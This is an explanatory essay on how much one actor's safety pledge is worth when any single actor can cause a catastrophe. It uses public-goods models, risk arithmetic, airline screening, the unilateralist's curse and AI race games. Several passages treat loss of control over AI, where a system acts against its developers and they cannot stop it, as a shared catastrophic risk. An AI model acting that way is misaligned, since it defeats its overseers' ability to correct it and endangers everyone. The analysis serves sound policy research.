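# What one actor's safety promise is worth when any single actor can cause the harm

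## Harms that need only one actor

A safety assurance, or pledge, is a promise by a state or company not to do something dangerous, or to do it only under stated safeguards. Governments have made such pledges about biological weapons and chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and companies now make them about artificial intelligence. A pledge's value depends a good deal on how the harm is caused. If the harm is the sum of what everybody does, an actor that stops removes its own share, but if one careless or hostile actor can cause all of it, a pledge from another actor may leave the danger roughly the same. The theory behind this difference comes from the economics of public goods, which everyone enjoys whether or not they helped pay for them.

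### The island and its dikes

The economist Jack Hirshleifer published the standard example in 1983, and Brooks retells it in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. Each inhabitant of Anarchia, a low-lying island, builds a stretch of dike against the rising sea. Water that comes over the lowest stretch floods the whole island, so everyone's protection equals the height of the lowest dike, however high the others have built.

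This is one of three simple rules for turning individual efforts into a shared result. Each of n people contributes some effort, written x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and the community gets a result, X. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian illustrates all three with the defences of a city.

- **Sum:** X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. There is one wall, and its strength depends on the combined effort of the builders.
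- **Minimum, or weakest link:** X = min(x₁, …, xₙ). The wall varies in height, and attackers come over at the lowest point. A convoy that sails at the speed of its slowest ship follows the same rule.
- **Maximum, or best shot:** X = max(x₁, …, xₙ). The city has several walls and only the highest one matters. Knowledge works like this too. Scott Barrett, an economist who wrote the opening chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), gives the example of the polio vaccines, which Americans developed for their own use and which now protect people everywhere.

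Many real cases lie between these. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a short correction to his original paper, ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each one a weight. Giving every contribution a weight of one produces the plain sum, while giving the smallest a weight of one and the rest zero produces the minimum. Weights that fall gradually describe a community in which the smallest contributions matter most but the others still count.

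### Why free riding is weaker under the minimum rule

Free riding means enjoying a good that others have provided. The temptation is strong under the sum rule, because a neighbour's effort can replace one's own. In Varian's two-actor example, the actor with the higher ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the other does none. Hirshleifer found that the minimum rule removes much of this temptation. An owner who leaves his stretch of the dike low reduces his own protection along with everyone else's, and no neighbour can make up the difference.

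Brooks reproduces a small game from a later textbook that shows the incentives in numbers. Two owners each decide whether to pay 1 to build. Each receives 2 if both build, and nothing otherwise. If both build, each gains 1. An owner who builds alone loses 1, and an owner who does not build breaks even. An owner who expects the other to build therefore does better by building too, but if each expects the other not to build, neither will. With these numbers, building is worthwhile only for an owner who thinks the other is more likely than not to build. Game theorists call this an assurance game, as opposed to a prisoner's dilemma, where not building is the better choice whatever the other side does.

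The stable outcomes range from no dike at all to the height that the least keen owner would want. Hirshleifer thought it reasonable to expect the highest of these. Varian gives one argument for this. If the owners build in turn and can see each other's work, the first has no reason to start low, because the second will match him up to the height she wants for herself. If the actors are all alike, this highest voluntary outcome is as good as any a planner could choose, however many actors there are. Under the sum rule, by contrast, each additional contributor widens the gap between what people do and what would be best for them all. Hirshleifer thought his result helped to explain the unselfishness that people often show in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing his duty.

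This assumes that everyone wants the good and can afford it. Suppose nine owners would pay for three metres of dike, but the tenth will build only half a metre. The nine will stop at half a metre too, because building higher would give them no extra protection. In Varian's terms, the actor with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for everybody. He also finds that when actors' costs differ, a larger group does worse under the minimum rule, because it is more likely to include someone for whom safety is very expensive. Under the sum rule a larger group does better, because it is more likely to include someone for whom safety is cheap.

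When an actor lacks the money to do its part, the others can pay for it. Smallpox eradication was a close fit to the minimum rule, since a disease that survives in one country is not eradicated. Barrett judges that nearly every country had enough reason to do its part once the others did, but some poor countries lacked the money. About $100 million in outside aid over roughly ten years helped cover the shortfall, and eradication has since saved the world an estimated $1.35 billion a year. Even so, voluntary donations were meagre and the campaign nearly failed.

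Money is less obviously a remedy when an actor lacks the will to prevent the harm. A government that prizes its germ weapons sees little benefit in a world without them, and a company that thinks the dangers of its technology are imaginary sees little benefit in guarding against them. Hirshleifer's result gives neither a reason to do more for safety, and these are the actors that other people worry about most.

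Brooks makes a different objection, that the island does not really obey the minimum rule. A nervous owner can build a dike around all of his own land, including the side that faces his neighbour. On a square island split equally between two owners, this takes three lengths of wall instead of two, so it costs half as much again, but he then stays dry whatever the neighbour does. It is wasteful if both owners do it, because they pay for five lengths between them, where a joint dike needs four. The objection is a good one, and it gives a useful test for any supposed weakest-link problem, which is whether careful actors can protect themselves from careless ones, and how much that would cost.

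### A strict minimum and a set of separate chances

People use the phrase "weakest link" for two situations that behave differently. One is a strict minimum, as on Anarchia, where only the lowest stretch of the dike matters. Raising any other stretch achieves nothing, and a second stretch as low as the lowest does no further damage.

In many other disasters, every actor runs some chance of causing the disaster, and one failure is enough to ruin everyone. Heal and Kunreuther (2003) analyse such threats in *You Only Die Once*, where the event can happen only once and the risk to each party depends on what the others do. Their examples include airline security and computer networks. Another of their cases, described by Knowledge at Wharton, is a firm with several divisions, any one of which can bankrupt the whole company if it fails. A careful division still lowers the firm's risk when another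 is careless, because the firm has one fewer way to go bankrupt. If a failure in one division doesn't change the chance of failure in the others, each additional careless division adds to the firm's risk.

If overall safety depends only on the least safe actor, a promise from anyone else changes nothing until that actor improves. If each actor has a separate chance of causing the harm, every kept promise removes some risk, though the amount depends on how dangerous the other actors remain.

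The incentives, however, look similar. A division gains less from spending on safety if another division may bankrupt the firm anyway, so it has less reason to spend as the others get more careless. Kunreuther and Heal show that this can lead to no division investing in safety, even though every division would be better off if they all did.

### Germ weapons, AI and the ozone layer

Barrett classes defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good, arguing that a pathogen released in any country would leave all the others vulnerable. His argument better fits a model in which each country adds a separate chance of release than one in which safety depends only on the least safe country. Ten states with germ-weapons programmes are more dangerous than one, because each programme is another place where a pathogen could escape or somebody could steal or use it. The argument also applies best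 to contagious agents. Anthrax hardly ever passes from person to person, so an attack with it would do most of its damage near the point of release. Countries can also build something like Brooks's inner wall by stockpiling vaccines. Barrett expects them to rely too heavily on stockpiles, because a country that prevents an attack gets only a fraction of the benefit and cannot count on others to prevent attacks.

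Loss of control over AI means that a system acts against its developers' intentions and they can no longer stop it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, applies all three rules to AI and uses the weakest-link rule for the worry that unsafe development in any one place could endanger everyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) builds the same idea into a model of the race towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. The model assumes that a developer whose system pursues the wrong goals brings ruin on the winner and the losers of the race alike. Nobody has observed such an event. If the assumption is right, loss of control is close to "one is enough", and it is hard to see what inner wall could contain it. Here too, each reckless developer adds a separate chance of disaster.

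Other harms from AI add up case by case, so a company that blocks them spares at least some of the people its own product would have hurt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) discusses one example, sexual images that people make of others without their consent, where the victims suffer harm that the developer does not. Blomquist and colleagues also point to a best-shot element, because a breakthrough in proving mathematically that a system behaves as specified would help every developer, whoever found it.

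Each tonne of ozone-destroying gas adds the same damage to the ozone layer wherever it is released, so a country that cuts its emissions reduces the total damage even if no other country follows. Replacement, in which a rival does what the pledging actor has given up, can undermine the benefit. Barrett describes how this happens through trade. Cutting pollution raises costs for a country's own industry, production shifts to countries that have made no cuts, and their emissions rise.

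### Kinds of assurance

A unilateral pledge binds its maker whatever others do, while a conditional pledge takes effect or lapses depending on what named others do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains elements of both. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists the plans it expects to carry out regardless of what any other company does. It separately lists "competitor-contingent commitments", which apply where it can be confident that other relevant developers are taking the same precautions. It justifies the split with a weakest-link argument: if one developer paused while the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Some of the policy is weaker than either kind of pledge. Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public targets against which it will grade itself, not as hard commitments.

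Pledges also differ in whether they are verified, meaning outsiders can check them, and whether they are legally binding, meaning a court or regulator can enforce them. Anthropic, for instance, aims to have independent experts review its published risk reports. If a promise isn't legally binding, its maker can rewrite it. Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions since September 2023, although a new version isn't necessarily weaker. Voluntary promises sometimes lead to laws. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the safety frameworks that AI companies first adopted by choice served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Legal form adds less between states, because no world government can enforce a treaty and a state can decline to join one.

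### Three questions to ask of a promise

The direct value of a safety promise is how much it lowers the probability of harm if everyone else behaves as before. Even a promise that is kept perfectly may have little direct value. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), a critique of OpenAI's safety policy, argues that even if the company dealt with every risk from its own systems, other developers might still release dangerous ones.

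A promise's value also depends on whether outsiders can verify that its maker is keeping it. Scientists can measure ozone-destroying gases in the air, but a laboratory that makes germ weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines. A promise that its maker secretly breaks has no direct value, because it removes no risk. Rivals also have little reason to respond to restraint they cannot see. Varian's owners settle on the best available height because each can see what the other has built.

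A pledge can also influence other actors, and their responses can raise or lower the probability of harm. Brookings' *Interdependent Security* describes "tipping", in which one company in a strategic position, or a small group of companies, leads all the rest to invest in safety. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models the race to general AI and finds that both sides race as if the danger were not there, because a developer that holds back gains nothing by waiting if it suffers the catastrophe anyway when its rival fails.

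## How much risk one promise removes by itself

Where each actor has its own chance of causing the disaster, a short formula gives a pledge's direct value. Write actor i's chance as pᵢ. If the chances are independent, so that one actor's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely, the world escapes only when every actor avoids failing. The chance of that is the product of all the separate chances of avoiding it, and the rest is the total risk:

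Total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

A perfect pledge takes one actor's chance to zero. If everyone else carries on as before, the total risk falls by

pᵢ × the product of (1 − pⱼ) for all the other actors

If five actors each have a 5% chance of causing the disaster, the total risk is 22.6%. A pledge that eliminates one actor's risk lowers the total to 18.5%, a fall of 4.1 percentage points. The fall is less than 5 points because in some of the cases where that actor would have caused the disaster, another actor would have caused it anyway.

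Engineers use the same quantity for machines that stop when any one part fails. Rausand's *Component Importance* calls it a part's "improvement potential", the reliability gained by swapping the part for a perfect one. It equals the chance that the part fails multiplied by the chance that all the other parts work, in which case this part decides the outcome.

### Why the first pledge is worth least

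The second factor grows as more actors pledge, because fewer of them are left to cause the disaster.

| Actors that have pledged | Total risk at 5% each | Points removed by the latest pledge | Total risk at 50% each | Points removed by the latest pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.6% | | 96.9% | |
| 1 | 18.5% | 4.1 | 93.8% | 3.1 |
| 2 | 14.3% | 4.3 | 87.5% | 6.3 |
| 3 | 9.8% | 4.5 | 75% | 12.5 |
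| 4 | 5% | 4.8 | 50% | 25 |
| 5 | 0% | 5 | 0% | 50 |

If each of five actors has a 50% chance of causing the harm, the first pledge removes 3.1 points of risk and the last removes 50, although the five promises are identical. Each pledge doubles the chance of avoiding harm, but the first only raises it from 3.1% to 6.3%, while the last raises it from 50% to 100%. Someone can therefore argue that a lone promise is nearly useless or that every promise is needed, depending on which pledge they look at. Together the five remove 96.9 points, or 19.4 each if they share the credit equally, which is arguably the fairer figure for a pledge that an actor makes as part of a joint plan.

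If each actor has a 5% chance of causing disaster, the first pledge removes 4.1 percentage points of risk and the last removes 5, so the order hardly matters. A lone promise is therefore nearly useless only if the other actors are so dangerous that disaster is likely whatever the pledging actor does.

People seem to find this kind of multiplication hard. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, studied how people divide a budget between different types of catastrophe, whose risks combine in the same way as the risks from different actors. Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% gives a 3.6% chance of surviving both, while raising the 40% to 80% gives only 3.2%. Most people would probably guess that the second change is better. In the experiments, which had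 2,072 participants in all, people spread the budget too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive, even when the instructions stressed the chances of survival. The tasks were abstract and the arithmetic wasn't easy, but the results are a reason to calculate what one promise is worth before trusting a hunch.

### Pledges that are doubtful or only partly effective

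Few pledges are perfect. Rausand shows that total reliability changes linearly with the reliability of any one part if the others stay fixed, so a pledge that removes, on average, some fraction of an actor's risk is worth that fraction of a perfect pledge. If an actor has a 60% chance of keeping its pledge in full, and its risk otherwise stays at 5%, the pledge is worth 60% of 4.1 points, or about 2.4. A pledge certain to cut the actor's risk from 5% to 2% is worth the same, since it also removes 60% of the risk.

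This average can mislead when an actor is most likely to break its promise at the worst time. A government might keep its promise through decades of peace and drop it in a war, when its weapons programme would be most dangerous. Suppose four of the actor's five points of risk come from crises and one from ordinary times. A promise that holds only in ordinary times then removes about 0.8 points, however rare crises are.

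### "If we don't, someone else will"

These figures assume that the other actors don't change their behavior. Suppose instead that when one of the five withdraws, its customers and staff move to a rival, whose chance of causing disaster rises from 5% to 8%. The total risk is then 21.1%, and the pledge reduces it by 1.5 points instead of 4.1. If the rival's risk reaches 9.75%, the pledge has no benefit, and above that it increases the total risk. With the rival at 12%, the total is 24.6%, 1.9 points higher than if nobody had pledged. The benefit would also disappear if the risk from each of the four remaining actors rose from 5% to about 6.2%.

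Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* records that Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, argued in July 2002 that if Britain stopped selling arms, someone else would supply the same ones. This argument depends on how much a rival's activity increases, though people often state it as a general truth. For the five actors here, it holds fully only if one actor's withdrawal raises a rival's risk from 5% to at least 9.75%. If the rival's risk rises only to 8%, the 3-point increase is 63% of the 4.75 points needed to cancel the pledge's benefit, so the pledge keeps the other 37% of its value.

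Whether replacement is that large depends on the rival. The rival may lack the money or skill to take over the work, or need several years to catch up. If it is already working as fast as it can, it would have run the same risks anyway and has replaced nothing. But a rival can easily replace a seller of standard goods, and may do so within weeks.

The argument is stronger when the actor that withdraws is more careful than the one that takes over. If one actor has a 2% risk and four others have 5% each, the total risk is 20.2%. If the careful actor withdraws and one rival's risk goes from 5% to 8%, the total rises to 21.1%. A careful company can therefore be right that its withdrawal would do harm. But the claim depends on the company's own risk and the increase in its rival's, and the company has a motive to underestimate the first and exaggerate the second.

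Replacement also can't be a good reason for every actor to continue. Each of five actors may be right that the other four would take its place, but if all five stop, nobody is left to do so and the whole risk disappears. The replacement effect weakens as more actors pledge.

We can't tell much about how large replacement is from how often people use the excuse that someone else would do the harm anyway. In the experiments of *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), people didn't use this excuse when a social norm marked the selfish act as immoral. Without such a norm, they were more inclined to act selfishly when someone else could have stepped in. *If not me, then who?* (2024) treats replacement as a matter of degree. In its model, people hold someone more responsible the harder that person would have been to replace. That seems closer to the truth than an all-or-nothing rule. An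 actor may also have good reasons to refuse that don't depend on replacement, such as not wanting to be the one who does the harm, but those reasons don't make anyone safer.

### Flaws that everyone shares

The formula doesn't hold if the actors would all fail for the same reason. Suppose all five rely on one method, which has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that causes disaster wherever anyone uses it. The total risk is then 5%, not 22.6%, and it stays at 5% until the last of the five stops using the method, when it falls to zero. Rausand warns that the standard measure of a part's importance doesn't apply to parts that can fail from a common cause.

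Most real cases probably combine separate and shared risks. If each actor has a 3% risk of its own and all of them share a 2% risk, each is still about 5% dangerous, as before. But the total risk is now 15.8%, and the first pledge removes only 2.6 percentage points. The total is lower than it would be with five fully separate risks, but one actor also achieves less by stopping alone. That actor might do more good by finding the shared flaw and telling the others, provided they then fix it.

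### Risk that returns every year

When a danger persists, the amount of risk one pledge removes depends on the period considered. If each of the five actors has a 5% chance of causing disaster every year, the total risk over five years is 72.3%. One permanent pledge lowers it to 64.2%, a reduction of 8.1 points, which is about twice the one-year figure. Over ten years, the pledge lowers the risk from 92.3% to 87.1%, a reduction of 5.2 points. Over thirty years, it removes less than 0.2 points, because at least one of the other four actors is almost certain to have caused a disaster by then.

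The pledge's main benefit is delay. The average wait for a disaster is 4.4 years with five actors and 5.4 with four, so one actor's permanent restraint adds about a year. That year may matter a lot if people use it to develop a vaccine or negotiate a treaty, but very little if nothing else changes.

The promise must also last. An actor that stops for the first year and then resumes lowers the ten-year risk by only 0.4 points.

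### When only the worst actor counts

So far, the example has assumed that all five actors are equally dangerous. Suppose instead that four each have a 5% chance of causing the harm and the fifth has a 50% chance, which makes the total risk 59.3%. A perfect pledge from the reckless actor cuts that total by 40.7 percentage points, while one from a careful actor cuts it by 2.1. Engineers reach the same conclusion about a chain of parts, where improving the weakest part first helps most.

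Under a minimum rule, where the least safe actor alone sets everyone's safety, the careful actor's pledge would remove no risk instead of 2.1 points. The total risk would be 50%, and the reckless actor's pledge would cut it to 5%. If two actors each posed a 50% risk, a pledge from one would not reduce the total until the other made it too. When each actor has a separate chance of causing the harm, the situation is closer to the cases between the minimum and the sum, which *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) calls "weaker-link" public goods.

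### Good intentions and the chance that someone acts

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this problem can arise even among actors who all want what is best for everyone. The paper covers projects that any one member of a group could start alone, such as publishing dangerous research or cooling the planet by putting sulphate particles into the air. Each actor estimates the project's value to the world and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The estimates contain random errors, and the most optimistic actor decides for the whole group. A similar thing happens at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who has overestimated the prize the most.

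The mathematics is the same as for the five dangerous actors. If each of N actors has a probability p of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Bostrom and his co-authors consider a project whose true value is −1, where actors' errors in estimating that value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor would go ahead 15.9% of the time. The chance that at least one does rises to about 50% with four actors and 58% with five. No actor in the model is selfish or biased towards acting. One of the paper's real examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859, which many others could have done but hadn't. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

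An actor who understands the curse can compensate for it by requiring stronger evidence before acting. When both the true values of projects and the errors have a standard deviation of 1 around zero, the best rule for a group of two is to act only on estimates above 0.54. For a group of four, the threshold is 1. For the bad project above, a threshold of 1 cuts each actor's chance of going ahead from 15.9% to 2.3%. If all four adopt it, the chance that someone acts falls from about 50% to 9%. If only one does, it falls to 42%. The threshold blocks fairly few good projects. Even if all four use it, a project with a value of +1 would still go ahead about 94% of the time. As with a promise to stop, one actor's promise to be cautious helps a bit, but most of the benefit comes when the others join.

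Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which actors in this position hold back enough to cancel the group's tendency to act too often. They could set higher thresholds for acting, share what they know, or accept a majority vote. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause lasted until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for the work.

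The main objection is that much historical progress came from people who ignored the majority. According to the paper, universal conformity would probably not have done more good than harm in the past. It discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War and would probably have lost a vote among the officials who had access to them. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, adds that institutions often catch mistakes later. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because it will go through many more tests before it reaches patients. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme harms, badly regulated fields and new technologies. That seems right, and it also answers much of the historical objection, because society can usually recover from a failed invention or an embarrassing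 leak, but nobody can recall a contagious virus after it has escaped.

### Careless neighbours and the value of protection

So far each actor's risk has been a fixed number, but actors choose how much to spend on safety, and they gain less from it when others are careless. Kunreuther and Heal call this interdependent security. Their main example is baggage screening. An airline can check its own passengers' bags, but it usually has no time to check bags transferred from other airlines. By their account, the bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag that a terrorist had checked in at Malta. The bag changed planes at Frankfurt and London, and neither airport inspected it.

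In their two-airline example, an airline that doesn't screen bags has a 20% chance of an explosion from one of its own bags and a 10% chance of passing a bomb to the other airline. These numbers are unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic simple. An explosion costs 1,000 and screening costs 185. If the other airline screens, screening saves an expected 200, which is more than it costs. If the other airline doesn't, there is a 10% chance that a bomb from that airline will destroy the plane anyway, so screening saves only 180, which is less than it costs. This reduction of 20 is the same discount that applies to a pledge's direct value when other actors remain dangerous.

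So either both airlines screen, at a cost of 185 each, or neither does, and each expects to lose 280. This is an assurance game, like the one between the two dike owners.

The discount can be much larger when harm spreads. A bomb explodes once, on one plane, so an airline that screens still saves 181 when the other nine don't. A computer virus can spread from one machine to all the rest, so with the same probabilities, protecting one of ten computers saves only about 77 if the other nine are unprotected. The saving approaches zero as the number of unprotected machines grows. If loss of control over AI spreads harm the way a virus does, a developer with many careless rivals has little selfish reason to spend money on safety, even if it takes the danger seriously.

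### How a few adopters can tip the rest

Tipping is the same effect in reverse. When one actor becomes safe, protection becomes more valuable to its neighbours. Heal and Kunreuther's general model (2004) includes an example with three airlines. Two of them each face a 10% risk from their own bags, and screening costs each of them 85. The third is the main source of danger. It has a 30% chance of passing a bomb to each of the others, and its screening costs 200. An explosion again costs 1,000.

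Screening would cost each of the two airlines that pose smaller risks 85. While nobody screens, it is worth only 63 to each of them, so they don't buy it. If the third airline starts screening, its bombs no longer reach them and the value rises to 90. Both then screen, so one airline's decision has tipped the whole industry. If one of the two had faced a cost of 95, the other would have screened first. That would have raised the value of screening to 100 for the last airline, which would then have screened too.

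The third airline won't start this by itself, because screening costs 200 and is worth only 162 to it while the others do nothing. A subsidy of just over 38 would make screening worthwhile, and the other two could afford to pay it many times over, since each expects to lose 433 if nobody screens. Heal and Kunreuther find that the smallest group able to tip the others consists of the actors that impose the most risk on everybody else, and that persuading this group is also the cheapest way to get everyone to invest. A promise from an actor that was already nearly safe is therefore unlikely to tip anyone.

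Tipping can happen only if the harm can occur just once or does little extra damage the second time. It doesn't happen with research that everyone can copy, or with a fully effective vaccine, because each person who takes the vaccine gives the others less reason to take it. Even in the airline example, tipping depends on the costs. If screening cost the two smaller airlines 95 each instead of 85, the third airline's decision to screen would still raise the value of screening to 90 for each of them, but neither would follow.

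## When a promise changes what others choose

In the airline example, one company's decision to screen its bags led the other two to do the same at one price of screening but not at another. Similarly, whether a promise changes what rivals do depends on what they stand to gain by holding back and by racing ahead.

### The same promise in different games

In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate gives the other players no reason to do the same. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, a survey of what talk can achieve when nobody can enforce it, give an example in which Susan and Roberto share a project. If both work hard, each gets 7, and if both slack, each gets 6. If only one works hard, that one gets 5 and the slacker gets 8. Suppose Susan promises to work hard. Roberto does better by slacking whether he believes her (8 instead of 7) or not (6 instead of 5). If she breaks her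 promise, it changes nothing. If she keeps it while he slacks, she gets one point less than if both had slacked, and he gets two more.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that when players meet repeatedly, the threat of retaliation and the hope of future favours can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to an assurance game, like the one between the dike owners. A promise is useful in such a game because a player who believes it has a reason to hold back too. Rivals gain nothing by retaliating after a disaster that ruins everyone, but they can still respond to reckless behaviour beforehand.

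A promise of restraint can also backfire. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, describe a weaker-link problem in which each of two countries can spend 2 on a shared protection. If one country pays, both get a benefit of 3, and if both pay, the benefit is 4. A country that pays alone therefore nets 1 while the other gets 3. If both pay, each nets 2, and if neither does, each gets 0. Each country wants to pay only if the other won't, so a believable promise to pay gives the other country a reason not to. Game theorists call this Chicken, and a country does best by convincing the other that it won't pay.

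There is disagreement about which game AI developers are playing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence, with an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe if they race. The outcome depends heavily on how bad each state thinks losing control would be, compared with the value of winning. If they think it bad enough, both pause and no promise is necessary. If they worry much less, both race, especially when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, they face an assurance game. There is also a lopsided case in which the leader, likely to win anyway, pauses out of caution, while the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) similarly found that players who fell behind in a laboratory race chose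 the unsafe option more often. The same pledge to pause could reassure one rival and encourage another to speed up, and a government that makes it may not know which kind of rival it has.

### How much confidence restraint needs

Suppose five developers are in an assurance game. A developer that holds back gets 4 if all the others do too and 0 if anyone races, while a developer that races gets 3 whatever the others do. If a developer thinks all four rivals will hold back with probability q, it expects 4q from holding back, which is more than 3 only if q is above 75%.

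The 75% applies to the chance that all four rivals hold back. If a developer thinks each rival has an independent 80% chance of holding back, the chance that all four will is only 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). It should therefore race, even though it thinks each rival is probably trustworthy. Each pledge it fully believes raises one of the 80% figures to 100%.

| Rivals with a fully believed pledge | Chance that all four hold back | Average payoff from restraint (racing pays 3) |
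|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 1.64 |
| 1 | 51% | 2.05 |
| 2 | 64% | 2.56 |
| 3 | 80% | 3.20 |
| 4 | 100% | 4.00 |

The developer changes its choice only after the third pledge. But that pledge would have achieved nothing without the first two, so it doesn't deserve all the credit.

Pledges do much less when rivals only partly believe them. If all four rivals pledge and this raises the developer's trust in each from 80% to 90%, its combined confidence in all four is still only 66%. Without any fully believed pledge, the developer would need about 93% confidence in each of four rivals, or 97% in each of ten.

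These figures assume that the rivals decide independently, which may be too pessimistic. If all four make the same choice, perhaps because they watch one another closely or answer to the same government, the chance that they all hold back is 80% even without pledges.

The 75% comes from the payoffs, and other people can change those. Askell and her co-authors give a general condition for two players, in which a is the payoff when both cooperate, b the payoff from cooperating alone, c the payoff from defecting while the other cooperates, and d the payoff when both defect. If p is the chance that the other player cooperates, cooperation is worthwhile when

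p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

In an assurance game, this means p must exceed (d − b) / (a − c + d − b). With a = 4, b = 0 and c = d = 3, the threshold is 75%. It falls to 50% if the payoff from mutual restraint rises from 4 to 6, if fines or liability cut the payoff from racing to 2, or if protection leaves a restrained developer with 2 instead of 0 when others race. At 50%, a single believed pledge is enough, because it raises joint confidence from 41% to 51%. A government that wants one company's promise to influence the others might therefore do more by changing the payoff from racing than by asking for a stronger promise.

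### Why a promise may carry no information

The discussion so far has assumed that rivals believe the pledges. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that they may have no reason to. In his example, two hunters, whom Farrell and Rabin call Artemis and Calliope, each choose between stag and rabbits. If both hunt stag, each gets 9, and if both hunt rabbits, each gets 7. If only one hunts stag, she gets nothing, while the other has the rabbits to herself and gets 8. Whichever Artemis plans to hunt, she does better if Calliope hunts stag. She would therefore promise to hunt stag in either case, so Calliope learns nothing from the promise.

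Farrell and Rabin call a promise "self-committing" if its maker would want to keep it once others believed it, and "self-signaling" if its maker wants others to believe it only when it is true. Susan's promise to work hard is neither. Artemis's promise to hunt stag is self-committing, since she would rather do so if Calliope does, but it isn't self-signaling.

Aumann's objection doesn't apply to the five developers as described, because racing pays 3 whatever the others do, so a developer that plans to race gains nothing from deceiving them. Real developers that race probably do gain from deceiving rivals, for instance by winning customers from companies that have slowed down. Suppose racing pays 3.5 when all four rivals hold back. A false pledge can then earn its maker half a point, which makes pledges less believable. Developers also need more confidence in their rivals before they hold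 back, 86% rather than 75%, and three fully believed pledges are no longer enough.

Farrell and Rabin accept the logic but suspect that talk would still do a lot to get the hunters to choose the stag. If Artemis expects Calliope to believe her, her best choice is to do what she said. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, judges both views internally consistent, because the outcome depends on what the players believe about each other. He quotes Farrell's earlier suggestion that Aumann is right about a player who decides before speaking, but that the case is less clear when the player speaks first. By that reasoning, a company's promise is harder to believe if it has already bought the computers for its next model. Charness's experiments mostly favoured Farrell and Rabin, while those in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* gave Aumann more support.

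A promise is more informative if making it requires a sacrifice. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) finds that states can reassure each other with costly signals if trustworthy states will risk more for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. In the developer example, if a sincere developer's pledge moves everyone from racing to restraint, its payoff rises from 3 to 4, a gain of 1. A developer that means to race anyway gains only 0.5, from its rivals' restraint. Both would make a promise that required no sacrifice. If making the promise lowers a developer's payoff by 0.7, perhaps by delaying a product, only the sincere developer will make it.

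An expensive gesture shows that a company's promise is sincere only if insincere companies wouldn't make the same gesture. Even a large expense may fail this test, because a rich company that intends to race may afford it more easily than a poor company that intends to stop. Verification avoids this problem because rivals who can see whether a developer is racing don't need to work out its motives, though they do need to find out in time to respond.

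### One-sided promises in models of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level. If the winner chose 0.7, the risk is 30%. The model also includes "enmity", or how much a team minds losing to another. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

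If two teams have an enmity of 1 and skills that vary randomly between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own skill or the other's, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, both choose full safety and the risk disappears.

Armstrong and his co-authors don't examine a one-sided pledge, but their formulas can easily be extended to cover one. Suppose one of the two teams promises full safety and keeps its word, but the other doesn't believe it and keeps its own safety level at 0.5. The pledging team's chance of winning drops from 50% to 12.5%, and the risk of disaster falls only to 44%. If the other team does believe the promise, it can be more careful too, because it no longer has to skip as many precautions to win. Its best safety level rises to about 0.82,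 the risk of disaster falls to 12%, and the pledging team wins a third of the time. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the rival's response, which depends entirely on whether it believes the pledge.

This result is more hopeful than the one for the lopsided race of Roussel and colleagues, where the leader's pause gives the trailing state a chance to catch up. In the two-team race, the rival also wants its own AI to be safe, and the first team's caution lets it have more safety while giving up less. But the promise isn't self-committing, because once the rival has become more careful, the first team would do better by secretly lowering its own safety to about 0.7.

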